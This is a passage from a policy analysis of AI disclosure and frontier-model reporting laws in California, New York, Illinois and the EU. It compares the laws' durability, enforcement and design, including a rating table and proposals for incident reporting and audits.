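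*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) helps explain why companies resist such duties. It treats the people who build or use decision software as agents of the public whose private interests can differ from the public's. A lender may say secrecy protects trade secrets or stops applicants from gaming its score. Even if that is true, secrecy also keeps the public from seeing when the score works badly.

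Their remedy starts with information that reveals little about a system, such as its error rates and the outcomes for different groups. Large disparities would create a rebuttable presumption that the company should disclose more. Under this approach, a very low impact ratio in a New York City hiring audit would start an inquiry. That would make the audits more useful but give employers another reason not to publish them, so the city would first need a way to find out who uses these tools.

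Matching existing industry practice seems to have helped laws pass more than it helped them stay in force. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills on frontier models failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators added an independent audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before passage, and New York's bill also lost its audit requirement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed a wider shift in state bills from liability toward transparency after the veto of SB 1047. The frontier laws in force had therefore lost their most disputed provisions before anyone could roll them back.

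### Enforcement and start dates

Local Law 144 has lasted more than three years with few published audits and little enforcement. Nutrition labels, a common model for AI disclosure, are also weakly enforced. Shen and colleagues cite a 1994 FDA sample in which 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Between 1998 and 2008, the agency won only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Governments also neglect their own duties. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review that could confirm implementation of fewer than 40% of 45 federal AI requirements.

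Weak enforcement does not guarantee survival, however. Colorado legislators replaced the 2024 act even though the attorney general had confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer. The EU's general-purpose AI rules survived despite having the largest fines of any frontier law. Companies' expectations of future enforcement probably matter more than the number of cases so far.

Start dates separate the cases better. Colorado, the EU and California (in its law on hidden marks) changed duties before they applied, and New York amended the RAISE Act eight days after it technically took effect. Utah is an exception because it narrowed a disclosure law that was already operating.

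The AI Act is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same lawmakers postponed its high-risk duties and left its general-purpose duties unchanged. But the general-purpose duties started earlier and also had a finished code of practice, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered more.

Taking effect early did not protect mandates from the US executive branch. Companies were already supplying model cards when HHS proposed to abolish the requirement, and AI developers were already reporting under Biden's order when Trump revoked it.

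### Limits of the evidence

About a dozen duties are too few to distinguish between this many explanations, especially as the cases are not independent. The developer reports, the notice rules for federal agencies and the health model cards all ended after the same change of president, so they are closer to one observation than to three. The frontier laws also share advisers. CSIS notes, for example, that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU's Code.

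The surviving mandates are also very new. SB 53 and AB 2013 have applied for eleven months. When the health model card duty had applied for that long, HHS had not yet proposed removing it, so it would have counted as a success in a comparison made then.

Counts of repealed laws can also mislead because they may include laws that expired as planned. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, a study of rules on misinformation, classifies 34 instruments as repealed or withdrawn and reports that a substantial proportion of these were emergency measures with fixed expiry dates. None of the AI duties in the table ended that way.

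### How a surviving duty can lose its value

Shen and colleagues trace ineffective disclosure laws to gaps in specification, enforcement and impact. A specification gap means the required information cannot serve the law's purpose.

AB 2013 shows how bargaining can create a specification gap. An early version of the bill required "a description" of each developer's datasets. After industry groups objected that the terms were vague and threatened trade secrets, legislators required only "a high-level summary", accepted ranges instead of exact numbers, and limited the law to generative AI.

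Google's resulting statement is brief and covers its generative AI services from advertising to YouTube. It says the datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic's summary is more detailed than Google's or OpenAI's, but Shen and colleagues find none of the three specific enough to protect copyright or personal data. The amendments probably helped AB 2013 pass, but they also made it much less useful to the people it was supposed to help.

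### Rating the frontier laws

In the table below, "strong" means a feature should help a duty last. For recipients and enforcement, it means the duty is more likely to produce information someone can use.

| Feature | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Medium: changing it takes a new statute, but Congress could override it | Medium: as in California, though a later official could delete any added rules | Medium: as in California | Strong: Parliament and the Council must agree to any change |
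| Content | Medium: facts are easier to defend in court than opinions about risk | Medium: same | Medium: same | Strong: the First Amendment does not apply |
| Recipient | Medium: an emergency office that needs more AI expertise | Strong: a dedicated office that can require more information | Strong: auditors see unredacted documents | Strong: the AI Office can demand full documents |
| Cost | Strong: low for companies that already publish frameworks | Strong: slightly higher, with registration fees | Medium: adds yearly audits | Medium: covers more models and requires more documents |
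| Organized users | Weak: a few nonprofits and researchers | Weak: none until it starts | Weak: auditors may become defenders later | Medium: the AI Office and companies that build on the models |
| Overlap with practice | Strong: mostly existing promises | Strong: same | Medium: audits go further | Strong: most leading developers signed the Code |
| Enforcement | Weak: small fines, no public case yet | Medium: larger fines and a dedicated office | Medium: larger fines and audits | Strong: large fines and power to test models |
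| Need for later standards | Strong: none, and already applies | Medium: none, but has not started | Weak: audits need qualified auditors by 2028 | Strong: the Code was ready, and the duties apply |

The EU's duties have the best prospects. Their main weakness is that the same lawmakers have just amended the AI Act quickly, and large European companies have already asked for a pause in these duties too. California's law is well protected within the state, but a federal ceiling on state requirements could displace it. The Illinois audits are the most vulnerable. They cost more than the other requirements, and no other state has them. Opponents also have almost 18 months between the governor's signature and the start date to seek a repeal or delay, compared with a little more than 20 months in Colorado.

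The California, New York and Illinois laws all allow for future federal rules, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. If Congress required incident reports, a state agency could recognize the federal duty as equivalent to its own. A developer could then file a declaration and follow the federal rule instead, but breaking that rule would also violate state law. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits.

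Morrison Foerster thinks these clauses make courts less likely to find implied preemption, in which a federal law displaces a state law even though Congress did not expressly say so. KPMG, in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), is less sure how much of the risk they remove. The clauses would not help against an express ban such as Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act.

### Design choices for frontier reporting

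A lack of usage figures made model cards hard to defend, and frontier regulators can still avoid that problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is too early to assess in detail how SB 53 and the EU's rules affect risk management. Regulators therefore still have time to establish a baseline. California's emergency office could count how often the reports it receives lead it to warn another company or question a developer. If the totals were low, legislators would know that the reporting duty needed changing.

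Researchers are already using the published frameworks. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected 43 versions from twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. He then compared the changes with what the developers had announced. For every 100 material changes, a reader of the announcement would have:

- learned clearly about 36
- learned of 34 only that something in that area had changed
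- learned nothing about the other 30

Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Developers did not clearly announce 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of those that strengthened a commitment. The exact percentages are uncertain because language models did much of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently.

SB 53 requires developers to justify material changes but not to list them. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, which would take developers very little work, since they know what they have changed. Anthropic already publishes marked-up revisions of its main safety policy. But its portal no longer hosts three earlier versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, so readers can't check the list of changes against the old text. A law should also require developers to keep old versions online.

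Common forms would make incident reports easier to compare. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the three state laws have nearly identical definitions, so the states could accept a single form. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends linking first reports to later ones with an ID number and marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, a developer could identify its model within hours, estimate how many accounts were affected and explain the cause in a later report. A common form for published frameworks would be legally riskier after the AB 587 ruling.

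Confidentiality can encourage honest reporting. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives the example of EU aviation, where reporting is mandatory but the rules require authorities to remove identifying details and protect people who report honest mistakes from punishment. Anonymity is harder to preserve in an industry with only a few frontier developers, since readers could often guess which company a report concerned. Secrecy also leaves a reporting requirement with no outside defenders, as happened with the reports under Biden's order. Publishing short case summaries after a delay would be a reasonable compromise, even if readers could identify some of the companies.

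Officials also need a way to learn of incidents that companies don't report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests supporting independent incident databases and checking companies' reports against them. Employees are another source of information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that large developers in Illinois must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give employees who report monthly updates, and send directors quarterly summaries. New York could copy these requirements at little cost.

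Audits cost more, but they would let outsiders know whether a company follows its framework and create a profession with a commercial interest in defending the law. People disagree about how much the public should see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters report on a fight over what independent reviews make public. Illinois settled this by statute, requiring a summary and a redacted report. If auditors are scarce in 2028, legislators could borrow the EU Code's exception for developers that can't find qualified outside evaluators, which would be better than postponing the audits for everyone.

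Start dates are most likely to hold when companies can comply without waiting for a regulator. Fixed dates did not protect Colorado's act or the EU's high-risk schedule. If a duty depends on a later standard, the law could include a short default form for companies to use until the standard is ready.

Legislators should also prepare for a court to strike down part of a law. A severability clause asks judges to keep the rest, but this works only if they can separate the parts. Legislators should therefore put the duty to describe safety tests and the duty to judge the remaining risk in separate subsections, so that a court could block the second as compelled opinion and keep the first.

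### Whether light duties can become stronger

Reporting duties that require little provoke little opposition, so the features that help them last can also make them weak. SB 53 puts a light burden on developers partly because it doesn't require them to report events like the Hugging Face hack.

The usual reply is that legislators can strengthen a light duty later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes transparency as a weak instrument, but one that stronger instruments require. Environmental law offers a partial precedent. According to EconoFact, 1980s laws that let companies trade pollution permits built government expertise that supported later proposals to limit carbon emissions. Congress never adopted those proposals, but states that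 had learned to regulate carbon were more willing to pass stronger climate policies.

Some AI disclosure requirements have also expanded. Congress turned Trump's inventory order into a statute, and Illinois added audits to a law much like California's. After the Hugging Face hack, even OpenAI asked California to expand SB 53.

But light duties do not get stronger on their own. The referendum study attributes persistence mainly to people losing interest after a vote, and found no evidence that policies build their own support. A weak law could therefore stay weak for decades. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a related risk, which they call "legitimacy before protection", in which officials cite inventories and published plans as proof that they have AI under control while delaying rights that people can use. They present this as a possibility to test and have not shown that it happens.

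The reply is more convincing for frontier reporting than for hiring audits. New York City doesn't know which employers use automated tools, so it can hardly tell what its law misses. Frontier developers are few and easy to identify, and a serious incident will probably attract attention even if the law doesn't require a report. But a federal ceiling could take away the states' power to respond. Lawmakers who accept a light state reporting duty as a first step have good reason to oppose such a ceiling, unless the federal duties are strong from the start or Congress can be relied on to update them.
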